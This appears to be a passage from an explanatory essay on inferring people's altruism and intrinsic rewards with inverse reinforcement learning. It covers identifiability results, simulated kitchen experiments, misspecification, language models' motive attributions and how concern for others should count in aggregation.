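where r_i is its own intrinsic reward and λ_i its altruism weight. In a pair, this is the model from Ana's example. In a group of three, a λ of 1 means that she counts each of the other two at half. If everyone's λ is −1, the rewards always add up to zero, as in chess. If everyone's λ is *n* − 1, they all want the same thing.

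Agents' intrinsic rewards depend only on the situation and their own action, so Ana can help a partner only by changing the situation he will face next. Her concern for him therefore shows up only in how she treats the future, where potential shaping creates ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that with a single group, potential shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the observer already knows everyone's λ.

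An observer who doesn't know λ, the weight a person gives to others' welfare, can also mistake care for a private taste. Suppose Ana shares a kitchen with Ben and carries onions to his counter 88 percent of the time when she could do nothing instead. In a logit choice model with β = 1, carrying them must be worth 2 more to her than doing nothing. She may have a λ of 0 and enjoy the errand, or the errand itself may be worth −1 to her while her λ is 1 and the onions are worth 3 to Ben. Observing her on a shift with Cleo, to whom onions are worth only 0.5, can help distinguish these explanations. Ana would still carry them 88 percent of the time if she enjoys the errand, but only 38 percent if she does it out of care, because carrying them would then be worth −0.5 to her.

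The observer also has to find out how much Ben and Cleo value onions, and they may be altruistic or spiteful themselves. Ben may cook onions because he likes cooking, or because Ana likes serving the soup. So the observer must see him and Cleo with different people too.

Theorem 1 in the paper states when this works. It covers *n* + 1 agents who play in groups of *n*, with each agent appearing in at least two of the observed groups. If each agent's two groups satisfy a *rank condition*, the agents' behaviour determines every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. For three people who work in pairs, observing the three possible pairs is enough.

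The rank condition makes "sufficiently different groups" precise. Ana's partner is part of her environment, because what happens to an onion after she puts it down depends on what the partner does with it. If Ben and Cleo act differently, she faces two different environments. The observer asks whether he could reshape her rewards with one set of potentials when she is with Ben and another when she is with Cleo, and get the same new rewards in both cases. Each situation has two unknown potentials, one for each partner, and each action she can take in it places a constraint on them. The rank is the number of independent constraints. It has to be exactly one less than the number of unknowns, so that the only freedom left is to add a constant. In a game with 512 situations, this means 1,023 independent constraints on 1,024 unknowns.

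To prove the theorem, Villin and Dimitrakakis suppose that the observer has Ana's λ wrong and look for anything that could hide the mistake:

1. Potentials can't hide it. The rank condition allows them to change only by a constant, but the effect of a wrong λ depends on how much the others gain in each situation.
2. A change in Ana's own intrinsic rewards can't hide it, because a correction that worked in Ben's company would fail in Cleo's.
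3. A change in the others' intrinsic rewards can't hide it either. If the observer halved Ana's λ and doubled Ben's rewards, he could still explain what Ana does. But Ben would then have more at stake and should choose more consistently than he does.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The argument about Ben works only because all the agents have the same β and the observer knows its value. Suppose Ana's β and λ are both 1, but Ben is more consistent, with a β of 2, and onions are worth 3 to him. An observer who thinks Ben's β is 1 will explain his consistent choices by concluding that onions are worth 6 to him. The observer also infers from Ana's behaviour that Ben's onions add 3 to her own reward, and so sets her λ at 1/2 instead of 1. The observer has again confused care with consistency, but this time the error in Ana's λ comes from Ben's consistency rather than her own.

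The proof also assumes that the others have something to gain or lose. If Ben's and Cleo's intrinsic rewards never changed, Ana's λ would multiply a constant, and her choices could not reveal it. In practice, an observer can't learn much about her concern for people from choices that barely affect them.

Two groups can satisfy the rank condition and still be almost useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with one kind of agent in two environments. The agent wants to be in one of two places, but its actions have no effect on where it ends up in one environment and only a tiny effect in the other. The rank condition holds however tiny that effect is. But a reward function that assigns more reward to the wrong place fits the agent's behaviour almost perfectly, and anyone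 who used that function in an environment where actions matter would go to the wrong place. An observer with unlimited data could detect the small difference, but one with a realistic amount needs environments, or partners, that differ a lot.

The condition is also hard to check. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapt it from *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), which says that small errors in the observer's estimates of how the environment works can easily change the rank. The paper also proves that the condition always fails if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. Ana can't make it sunny, so her choices may not reveal how much she enjoys sunshine. Not knowing this does little harm to predictions of what she will do, but it could matter to someone who wants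 to know how well off she is.

### Estimating rewards and altruism together

Villin and Dimitrakakis don't expect anyone to verify the rank condition in practice. They instead use Bayesian estimation, which starts with a probability for each possible set of rewards and revises it using the data. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, had already done this for a single agent, estimating its preferences and consistency together. They recovered the preferences accurately even when the agent acted suboptimally by its own standards.

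The method for groups has two steps:

1. For each group, estimate how often each agent takes each action in each situation. A limited record is compatible with many such policies, so the method draws a sample of plausible ones.
2. Propose an intrinsic reward function and a λ for every agent. Work out what a noisy but sensible agent with those rewards would do, given how the rest of its group behaves, and compare this with the sampled policies. The smaller the gap, the more probable the proposal.

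Ana's intrinsic rewards and λ are the same in every group, so a proposal that explains her behaviour with Ben but not with Cleo gets a low probability. The method also averages over possible values of β, so the observer doesn't have to know β.

A more direct approach would compute, for each proposal, an equilibrium in which everyone responds sensibly to everyone else. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried this, and it took about 6,200 seconds on their main test, compared with 384 for the two-step method. The two-step method doesn't require agents to be in exact equilibrium, but it still scores each proposal by how far the agents depart from the noisy-choice formula, so their description of it as free of assumptions about rationality seems too strong. If someone made the same mistake every time, the method would treat the result as something they wanted.

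### Tests on random games

In the main test, four simulated agents played randomly generated games in groups of three. Each game had 512 situations and five actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis drew each agent's λ at random between −5 and 5, and supplied 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split equally among all four possible groups. The table shows the error in the estimates of λ, scaled so that random guessing has an expected error of 1.

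| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Marginal Q-learning (an existing method) | not tested | 0.855 |
| Adversarial method (an existing method) | not tested | 3.313 |

For the two-step method, spreading the same amount of data over several groups cut the error in λ by more than 90% and the error in the intrinsic rewards by about 86%, which supports the theory. The existing methods did badly, and one did worse than guessing, but nobody had adapted them to learn from several groups, so the fairest comparison is between the two columns for the same method.

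The direct method's results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because it did nearly as well with one group as with four. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from the data alone, while a Bayesian method also uses its starting probabilities, which may happen to favour the right answer among those that fit the data. The simulated agents also behaved exactly as the direct method assumes. The method lost its advantage in games with four players, where it was much less reliable.

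The errors are squared, which makes them look smaller than they are. If random guessing means drawing λ uniformly between −5 and 5, a score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, and 0.352 to about 2.4. An error of 0.6 is small on a scale that runs from extreme spite to extreme altruism. But Ana's choice between X and Y depends on whether her λ is above 2/3, so an observer who is off by 0.6 could easily mistake a selfish Ana for one who is nearly ready to give.

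Further tests varied how consistent the agents were. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that inference was hard when agents were very erratic and also when they were nearly perfect. Erratic choices reveal little about preferences. A perfect chooser always picks the best option, whether it is better by a little or by a lot, so an observer needs occasional slips to tell how strongly she prefers it. If Ana picked Y every time, an observer would learn that her λ was above 2/3, but not whether it was 0.7 or 7.

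The results also depended on the starting probabilities. When these gave almost no information about which intrinsic rewards were likely, the estimates of those rewards became no better than guesses. The estimates of altruism were more sensitive to such settings than those of intrinsic rewards. Researchers can check their settings against the true values for simulated agents, but they can't observe a real person's λ directly.

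### A kitchen with unfriendly chefs

The second experiment tested whether the estimates were good enough to build a helpful partner. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs to make tomato soup in a small kitchen, where they could help each other by passing ingredients or hinder each other by blocking the pot. One chef got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All three were indifferent to their colleagues or slightly spiteful, with a λ between −0.25 and 0.

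Each method learned from 1,000 recordings and then had to produce an AI partner to replace one of two chefs. The partner pursued the replaced chef's estimated intrinsic reward plus λ times the remaining chef's estimated intrinsic reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied λ from adversarial to altruistic values. They measured the remaining chef's true intrinsic reward and compared it with the reward that chef received with an ideal partner that knew everyone's true rewards.

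| Method | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in how well the remaining chef did |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three groups | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one group | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Marginal Q-learning, one group | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The partner that had learned from all three pairs came close to the ideal partner at every level of altruism, although none of the chefs it learned from was altruistic. When the partner was built with marginal Q-learning, raising its intended altruism did not help the other chef, who sometimes did worse.

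Suppose one chef often stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague. A method given data from only this pair may infer that he enjoys standing there. An AI partner designed to benefit him would then help him keep his place by the pot, even though his self-interested goal is to deliver soup. Raising the partner's λ makes this worse because λ multiplies the mistaken estimate of what is good for him, which a selfish partner would ignore.

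The two-step method probably succeeded in the kitchen more because of its estimates of what each chef wanted than of how much they cared about one another. Its altruism error was only 0.008, but if random guesses range from −5 to 5, as before, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, which is as wide as the range from which the chefs' weights came. Assuming that every chef had a λ of zero would have been more accurate. The partner needed only estimates of the chefs' intrinsic rewards that weren't distorted by spite. It didn't need the chefs' weights, because Villin and Dimitrakakis set its own λ.

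### From simulated agents to people

Neither experiment involved people. The agents chose according to the noisy-choice formula and had a constant λ, as the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover these quantities when they exist, but real people may not have them.

A fixed λ is already doubtful for money. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the students who always divided their dollars equally had no single λ. In the experiment with Elaine, participants helped her far more when she seemed similar to them. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent's altruism doesn't depend on who it is with, and say that others could relax this. The assumption matters a great deal because their method learns by changing who the agent is with. In the onion kitchen, Ana carried onions less often for Cleo than for Ben because they were worth less to Cleo. She would do the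 same if onions were worth 3 to both Ben and Cleo but she liked Cleo less, with a λ of 1/6 towards her instead of 1. An observer who assumed that Ana had the same λ towards both might then underestimate how much Cleo wants onions.

The model could allow a separate λ for each ordered pair of people, but it would then have many more unknowns. With ten people, the original model has ten weights and the extended one has 90. Theorem 1 doesn't cover the extended model, and observing a person with a new partner would no longer give a second measurement of the same weight.

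Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. They think this is reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and note that agents without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they got to know one another. The assumption is a poor fit for Ana and a stranger. Even close colleagues can be wrong about each other's rewards, and such a mistake can again look like a lack of concern. If Ana's λ is 1, but she thinks onions are worth 1.5 to Ben when they are really worth 3, an observer who knows their true worth will infer that her λ is 1/2.

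Finally, the paper assumes that a given set of rewards leads to only one equilibrium, which isn't true in general. Two drivers who want only to avoid each other can both keep left or both keep right, and if they are consistent enough, either habit will persist. The theorem still holds, because it relies on behaviour that the observer has already seen. But the observer can't predict from rewards alone which side of the road two new drivers will use.

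### What a recovered weight leaves open

Even if all these assumptions hold and an observer finds that Ana's λ is exactly 1, he still doesn't know whether she wants Ben to do well for his own sake. λ is the weight on Ben's intrinsic reward in a formula that reproduces her choices. The formula would be the same if she got a warm glow in proportion to how much Ben benefits, if his good moods made her evenings pleasanter, or if she believed that God rewards her for every bit of good she does him. No set of groups can separate these cases as long as Ana's own benefit always rises and falls with Ben's.

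The method can detect instrumental help when the reward comes later in the same game. If Ana passes Ben an onion so that he will cook a soup that she can deliver, the calculation includes her reward for the delivery, so it can explain the favour with a λ of zero. But if she passes the onion because Ben drives her home after work, and the recordings stop when the kitchen closes, the observer may give her a positive λ because her benefit lies outside the game. The estimate therefore depends partly on which interactions the observer includes, and a year of data that covered the rides home might make the same help look selfish.

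Including the drive home would solve that problem. The observer could then check whether Ana still passed Ben onions on a shift when he had no car. In philosophers' terms, this tests whether her desire to help Ben is instrumental. Similarly, in the grocery example, only a change in what shopping leads to could show whether Ana shopped for its own sake. Cao and colleagues describe the basic challenge of inverse reinforcement learning as separating immediate rewards from future ones, which is much like separating ultimate desires from instrumental ones.

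The test is much harder when the reward for helping is a feeling. To find out whether Ana helps Ben only because his success pleases her, the observer would need situations like option Z, in which she could have the pleasure even if he didn't do well. Ordinary records of behaviour contain few such situations, because people usually feel good about helping when they believe it has worked. Even years of recordings from Ana's kitchen, with every possible set of colleagues, might not include a case where her pleasure or Ben's success occurred without the other.

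## What a learning system gets wrong when it assumes the wrong motive

Designers of a learning system rarely have records of every informative situation, so they fill the gaps with an assumption about people's motives. Suppose a system, or *learner*, has records of Ana picking Y over X nine times in ten, and its designers have allowed for only one kind of motive.

### Mistaking care for self-interest

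Suppose Ana is altruistic, with an altruism weight λ of 1.4 and a consistency parameter β of 1, but the learner counts only her own money. It values X at 6 and Y at 4, so no positive β can explain why she picks Y more than half the time. If β can't be negative, the learner sets it to zero, which would mean Ana chooses at random. If β can be negative, the learner estimates it at −1.1, which would mean she tends to pick what is worse for her. The learner then predicts that when the choice affects nobody else, she will take 5 dollars over 6 about 75 percent of the time, but she actually takes the 6 dollars 73 percent of the time.

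A helper that relied on this estimate would treat Ana's gifts as mistakes and quietly choose X for her. She values Y at 11 and X at 8.80, so she would lose the equivalent of $2.20 each time.

The learner could instead assume that Ana gets a private benefit worth 4.20 dollars from picking Y. This fits her choices until someone else guarantees the stranger's 5 dollars. Ana then usually switches to X, but the learner predicts that she will stay with Y. If the learner assumes that the benefit depends on the stranger having the money, it predicts the switch correctly. It is then wrong about Ana only when an option, such as Z, gives her the pleasant feeling without the stranger having the money.

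### Mistaking show for care

Now suppose Ana doesn't care about the stranger and gives because a good reputation is worth 4.20 dollars to her. A learner that assumes altruism estimates her λ at 1.4. When it chooses for her in secret, it picks Y, which leaves her with 4 dollars instead of 6 and does nothing for her reputation.

The effects of the mistake grow with the helper's powers. If the helper could move any amount of Ana's money to the stranger, dollar for dollar, it would secretly give him all of it, because it would value each dollar at 1.40 if he had it and at 1 if she did.

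Ana would probably notice an empty account. She is less likely to complain if a helper wrongly assumes she is selfish, since she ends up with more money than she expected. The stranger loses 3 dollars each time but may never learn that there was a choice, so the helper may get no feedback from the person it harms.

A learner can also wrongly infer that a person cares about others because their choice benefited somebody. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences and their decision errors together. The models' choices in economic games implied almost no altruism, even in two games where their partners earned more. This can happen because pursuing one's own payoff can also help a partner.

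### Which errors more data corrects

If the learner has the right model but has seen Ana choose only ten times, watching her longer will improve its estimates. If its model includes both care and reputation but it has only seen her choose in public, more public choices won't help, though a few secret ones will. If its model leaves out reputation, even secret choices can't lead it to the right answer.

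The table shows this last case. Ana's true λ is zero, and she picks Y 90 percent of the time in public and 12 percent in secret. The learner has the correct value of β, which is 1, and uses only λ to explain her choices.

| Share of Ana's choices that others could see | λ the learner settles on |
|---|---|
| All | 1.40 |
| Nine in ten | 1.18 |
| Half | 0.68 |
| None | 0 |

The learner's λ mostly measures how often Ana had an audience. A million more choices in the same proportions would only make the learner more confident in the wrong value. If half her choices were public, it would predict that she picks Y about 51 percent of the time in public and in private, which is wrong for both. Its designers could discover that something was missing if they thought to compare the two settings, because her behaviour would differ between them far more than chance would explain.

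### When the model of choosing is wrong

A learner can also include the right motives among its hypotheses but be wrong about how people turn motives into choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which of these mistakes are harmless. They assume unlimited data, so more data can't fix the errors that remain.

A learner that uses the noisy-choice formula will identify a person's best course of action as long as she takes her best actions more often than any others, even if her choices don't otherwise fit the formula. To rank all her possible courses of action correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes people choose perfectly has no such guarantee when a person departs from its model in any way.

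These guarantees hold only if the learner's model could have produced the behaviour the learner observes. They don't cover a learner that counts only Ana's money, because no positive β would make her prefer Y. They also apply only to the environment in which the learner watched her. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can ensure the right answer once the consequences of actions change, as they do when someone guarantees the stranger's 5 dollars.

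A wrong β stretches or shrinks all of Ana's rewards together, which leaves their order unchanged. But if an observer fixes the value of each of her own dollars at one, that part can't stretch or shrink, so the whole error goes into λ. Confusing a β of 2.2 with a β of 1 can then turn a λ of 1 into 1.4. A learner that only has to rank Ana's options can therefore tolerate a wrong β better than one that has to separate her self-interest from her concern for others.

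Mistakes about patience are more serious. Suppose Ana does Ben a favour that costs her 2 dollars and is worth 3 to him, and next month he returns a favour that is worth 3 dollars to her and costs him nothing. If she counts next month's rewards at 90 percent of their value, the exchange is worth 0.70 dollars to her, and self-interest explains her help. If the learner assumes she counts them at only 50 percent, it calculates that she loses 0.50 dollars. To explain how often she helps, it then has to add 1.20 dollars of concern for Ben, which is a λ of 0.4. If the learner instead overestimates her patience, it can mistake real concern for self-interest.

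*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a small error in the discount factor can make the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one. However small the error, for some true rewards the distance between the two can be at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same is true of small errors about how actions change the environment. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong ranking.

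Skalse and Abate also proved that almost identical behaviour can come from opposite rewards. If Ana picks Y 51 percent of the time, the formula ranks Y above X, and if she picks it 49 percent of the time, it ranks X above Y. This error may matter little, because their measure ignores how large the rewards are, and someone so close to indifferent hardly minds which option she gets. These are also worst cases, and they note that designers could avoid some of them by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, provided they don't rule out the true one.

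### Is generosity a value or a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate what people value from how they choose, so a learner that tries to infer both from behaviour can still make such errors. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

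Many different pairs therefore fit everything Ana does. The table gives five of them, ignoring random noise.

| What Ana values | How she chooses | What a helper would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Her own money and the stranger's equally | Picks what she values most | Pick Y |
| Only her own money | Makes the mistake of counting the stranger's money as well | Pick X |
| Having less money, and the stranger's having less | Picks what she values least | Get rid of the money |
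| Nothing | Has a fixed response to each situation | Anything |
| Doing exactly what she does | Picks what she values most at each moment | Copy her |

All five predict the same behavior from her in secret, at a higher price or under the guarantee. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one between care and a warm glow, which a change of situation can resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that however a helper acts when it knows nothing about a person's rewards, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

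Scientists normally choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair of rewards and planner that fits Ana's behaviour is enough to reconstruct that behaviour. Its description therefore can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
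2. The last two pairs in the table add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour, so they are among the simplest.
3. A realistic account also has to specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. It is therefore probably longer.
4. Reversing both the rewards and the planner, as in the third row, takes only a couple of minus signs. Simplicity can't tell an account of Ana from its opposite.

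The third step is a conjecture. It is supported by the many details a theory of human error would need, and by the fact that people have long tried and failed to find a simple one. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the right answer is short. But the fourth step doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough by itself to show that we can't determine what Ana values by choosing the simplest explanation.

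The noisy-choice formula has the same symmetry. If both β and all the values change sign, every probability stays the same. Assuming that Ana likes having money rules out the reversed account, but her choices can't establish that assumption because they fit both accounts equally well.

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart in practice. Some people give gladly to every collector who comes to the door, while others give just as often because they can't say no, and later wish they had refused. A helper should make the gift for the first kind of person, but might protect the second from the collector. Asking them would help, but their answers are also behaviour, and the learner could explain them away by assuming a sufficiently odd planner. The learner can treat expressed regret as evidence of a mistake only if it assumes that people usually mean what they say.

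### Borrowing assumptions from human psychology

People can judge one another's motives, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

For generosity, such assumptions might be that people like having money, often care about those close to them, and make more mistakes when rushed. With these assumptions, the learner would quickly rule out the last three rows of the table. It would also have some reason to distinguish the glad giver from the reluctant one, who might hide when the doorbell rings.

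In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only to one unlikely combination of cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may have the exact opposite goal, letting him win in order to charm him, and expect from his confidence that he will. Someone who watched her play when she knew his cards could tell which goal she had, but only if they already made the usual human assumptions about her.

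The reply works well against absurd explanations of behaviour, but less well where people disagree. A study from 1984 found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. One person may think giving away a tenth of one's income is admirable while another thinks it is foolish. A machine that adopted either person's assumptions would adopt that opinion too.

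Language models could be a good source of these assumptions, because they learn from huge amounts of text in which people explain each other's behaviour. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with people. Both rated, on a six-point scale, the possible motives of a doctor who discovered a colleague's fraudulent billing and either reported it or kept quiet. The table shows how much higher or lower each motive was rated when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet.

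| Motive | People | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought that a doctor who reported the fraud had a stronger sense of duty than one who kept quiet, but no more concern for others, while every model attributed more of both to him. The models still largely agreed with people about which doctors had the better character, so comparing only those judgments would not have revealed the difference.

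Newer models show a similar pattern. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that four recent Claude models rated the doctor who reported as 0.59 to 1.59 points more concerned for others than people did. To see where such ratings come from, they examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B. They trained a simple detector for each motive on short texts that stated why somebody had acted, then applied the detectors just before the model gave its rating. The detectors found little sign of hostility or self-interest, and the model rated both motives low. They also found little sign of concern for others, yet the model rated this motive highly. The detectors may miss some of what the model represents, and checking the Claude models in this way would require access to their internal workings.

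When people explained a similar case in their own words, 8 to 16 percent mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues. This motive appeared in at most 1 percent of Gemma's answers, but in 55 to 93 percent after Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge.

The whistleblowers are fictional, so they have no true motives to check against, and people may be too cynical about them. But a learner that took its assumptions from these models would probably mistake a show of care for real care more often than a person would.

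### Learning how much a group shares

Researchers have also tried to learn generosity from real people's behaviour. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 190 American adults who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino to play an online cooking game. They expected the Latino group to help more, based on earlier research.

Each player had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible, for 10 points each. A second chef in the next kitchen had to walk further for onions and signalled for help when passing the counter between the kitchens. The player could leave an onion there, but that left less time to make soup. Players didn't know that the other chef was a computer program.

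In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and white players shared 0.14. Players then switched to the harder kitchen, where the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. Those who had received help shared more when they returned to the easier kitchen, while the others shared about as much as before. So a player's generosity could change within a few minutes.

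The researchers used only the first round for training. They extracted 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. Of these, 476 ended in sharing. They grouped the recordings into four sets: Latino players, white players, players who shared, and players who didn't share in that recording. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function from each set, based on features such as where the chef stood and who had an onion.

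An onion for the other chef was worth 27% as much as an onion in one's own pot in the rewards learned from Latino players, and 8% as much in those learned from white players. The rewards learned from Latino players also favoured sharing more strongly in six new kitchen layouts, without further training.

The researchers then tried a different task, in which a simulated agent received an irregular salary, had to pay expenses, and could give money to a poorer agent one unit at a time. They matched "the other chef has an onion" to "the other agent has money" by hand and carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The agent with the Latino players' value donated more often.

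The study shows that a learner can recover a difference in how often two groups sacrifice something to help, and that the difference can persist when the kitchen changes. The donation task is weaker evidence, because an agent that gets more than three times as much reward for another's having money can be expected to give more. A better test would be to check whether Latino and white people differ in the same way when they play the donation game, which Oliveira and colleagues say remains to be done.

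The University of Washington, where the researchers worked, announced that the agents had learned "the altruistic values of the group they were trained on". This claim goes further than the evidence, because the study didn't measure what players believed or intended. The players may have cared about the other chef, thought it unfair to have the easier kitchen, enjoyed answering the signal, or wanted to look kind to someone they took for a person.

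The learned rewards show some sign of this ambiguity. Those learned from Latino players also placed a higher value on an onion being on the shared counter, where a player who enjoyed giving would want to put it. The researchers left this feature out of the donation task and kept the one about what the other chef had, in effect assuming that players cared about the result. If the players had wanted the warm glow of giving, the agent should perhaps have kept donating to someone who already had plenty.

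A player's group is also a poor guide to how much that player will share. The groups differed by an average of 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviations within them were 0.28 and 0.21. Women made up 78 percent of the white players and 52 percent of the Latino players, and men shared somewhat more, but the researchers report that the difference between the groups remained after they controlled for gender.

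### Judging others by one's own tastes

A learner that correctly assumes altruism still needs to know what is good for the other person. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built simulated agents that work this out from their own experience. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the same prediction to what another agent observes and does, which amounts to estimating how it would fare in the other's place. Earlier agents of this kind received the others' true rewards, information that people never have about each other.

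In one of their games, five agents eat apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Selfish agents rarely cleaned. Agents that cared about their estimates of one another's rewards harvested about as much as agents that knew the true rewards. When they also disliked inequality and took account of each other's prospects, each of the five did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The most productive group knew the true rewards and harvested 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got nothing. In another game, where agents had to leave apples uneaten so that more would grow, agents that knew the true rewards harvested more than those that estimated them.

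Every agent in these tests valued apples equally, so each agent's own tastes were a good guide to the others' tastes. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a version of the river game in which two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others. Agents that judged others by their own tastes still divided the rewards more evenly than agents that knew the others' true tastes. But the apples didn't go to the agents that valued them most in either case, so we can't tell from this test how much harm judging others by one's own tastes does.

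Ana might make a similar mistake. Suppose onions are worth 3 to her and 1 to Ben, but she thinks they are worth 3 to him too. An observer who shares her mistake would infer her λ correctly but keep bringing Ben onions. A good helper would recognise that she wants Ben to be better off and bring him something he likes more.

### Choices made under instructions

Companies that build language models often pay people to compare pairs of answers, and train the models to produce the kind these raters prefer. The raters usually receive written guidelines, so their choices may reflect what they think the company wants.

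Suppose Ana is a rater comparing two answers to a user who asked whether to lend money to a friend. She thinks the answer that encourages generosity is better, by 1 on her scale of value. Under the guidelines, raters are supposed to prefer the neutral answer, which leaves the decision to the user. Following the guidelines is worth 3 to her because she wants to keep her job. With a β of 1, she picks the neutral answer 88 percent of the time. A learner that ignored the guidelines would infer that she prefers the neutral answer by 2, but without the guidelines she would pick the generous answer 73 percent of the time.

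More comparisons under the same guidelines won't correct this, because her choices reveal only the difference between 3 and 1. The company could learn more by showing her the same pair of answers with different guidelines, or with no guidelines.

The cooking game raises the same problem. Players were paid a flat 2 dollars and told to deliver as many soups as possible. They may have cooked partly to follow the instructions, so the value they placed on an onion in their own pot may reflect obedience as well as self-interest. Two players might both value the other chef having an onion at 0.2, but one might take the instructions seriously and value an onion in her own pot at 2, while the other values it at 0.8. The second would look two and a half times as altruistic as the first, though they care about the other chef equally.

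None of this is a problem for a company that only wants its model to follow the guidelines. But if it wants to know what the raters themselves value, the most useful comparisons are the ones the guidelines don't cover.

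## How concern for others should count

Even after a learner has inferred exactly how much Ana cares about herself and about Ben, it still needs a rule for using that information when it acts for both of them. Suppose Ana and Ben share a helper that has time for only one repair. Fixing Ana's heating would add 10 to her well-being, and fixing Ben's oven would add 8 to his. Ana's altruism weight λ towards Ben is 0.5, and Ben's towards Ana is 0.

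| | Fix Ana's heating | Fix Ben's oven |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's well-being | 10 | 0 |
| Ben's well-being | 0 | 8 |
| **Total well-being** | **10** | **8** |
| Ana's full preference, including her concern for Ben | 10 | 4 |
| Ben's full preference | 0 | 8 |
| **Total of full preferences** | **10** | **12** |

A helper that adds up well-being fixes the heating, while one that adds up full preferences fixes the oven. Ana would rather have the heating fixed, because she doesn't care about Ben enough to give up the repair for him. But the second helper adds her concern for Ben to his own interest, and so it fixes the oven instead.

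### Counting the same benefit twice

To see what happens in general, write w_i for person i's well-being and λ_ij for the weight that i gives to j's well-being. Person i's full preference is then

U_i = w_i + (the sum of λ_ij × w_j over everyone else)

and adding up these preferences for the whole group gives

total = the sum over every person j of w_j × (1 + all the weights that others give to j)

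In the example, Ben's well-being counts 1.5 times and Ana's counts once. If Ben also had a λ of 0.5 towards Ana, each person's well-being would count 1.5 times. The totals would be 15 for the heating and 12 for the oven, so the helper would fix the heating. Counting concern therefore distorts the decision only when some people receive more of it than others.

Adding up people's full preferences, including their concern for others, can greatly distort how much each person counts. Suppose a woman has twenty friends who each give her welfare half the weight they give their own (λ = 0.5). Her welfare then counts 11 times, while that of a hermit whom nobody knows counts once. A helper that adds up full preferences would spare her a pain of 1 rather than spare the hermit a pain of 10.

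Giving everyone the same total influence doesn't help. Ana would then have to use a third of hers on Ben, while Ben would use all of his on himself. Her well-being would have a weight of two-thirds and his a weight of one and a third, which is worse for her than before.

### Caring and feeling better

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that the helper should fix the heating. Ben's gain already counts fully as Ben's, so Ana's concern for him gives no further reason to help him. Ng compares this with laws against neglecting children, which should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents', but not more. His argument also doesn't depend on adding up people's well-being. Fixing the heating gives one person 10 and the other nothing, while fixing the oven gives one person 8 and the other nothing. Any rule that ranks more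 well-being above less, regardless of who gets it, therefore favors fixing the heating.

However, Ng would leave out Ana's concern for others only when it doesn't affect how she feels. If Ben's good fortune makes her happy, her happiness is part of her own well-being and should count. Ng imagines drawing lots to decide which of two women must die, where the women are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would grieve for her. Most people would hope that the woman with the relatives survives, and Ng thinks they would be right, because her death would cause more suffering.

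If Ana would get 4 units of pleasure from Ben's working oven, fixing it produces 12 units of well-being, and the helper should do that. If she cares about Ben but would feel no better when his oven works, the helper should fix the heating. Her choices can reveal a λ of 0.5 in both cases. The difference between the cases is much like Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment.

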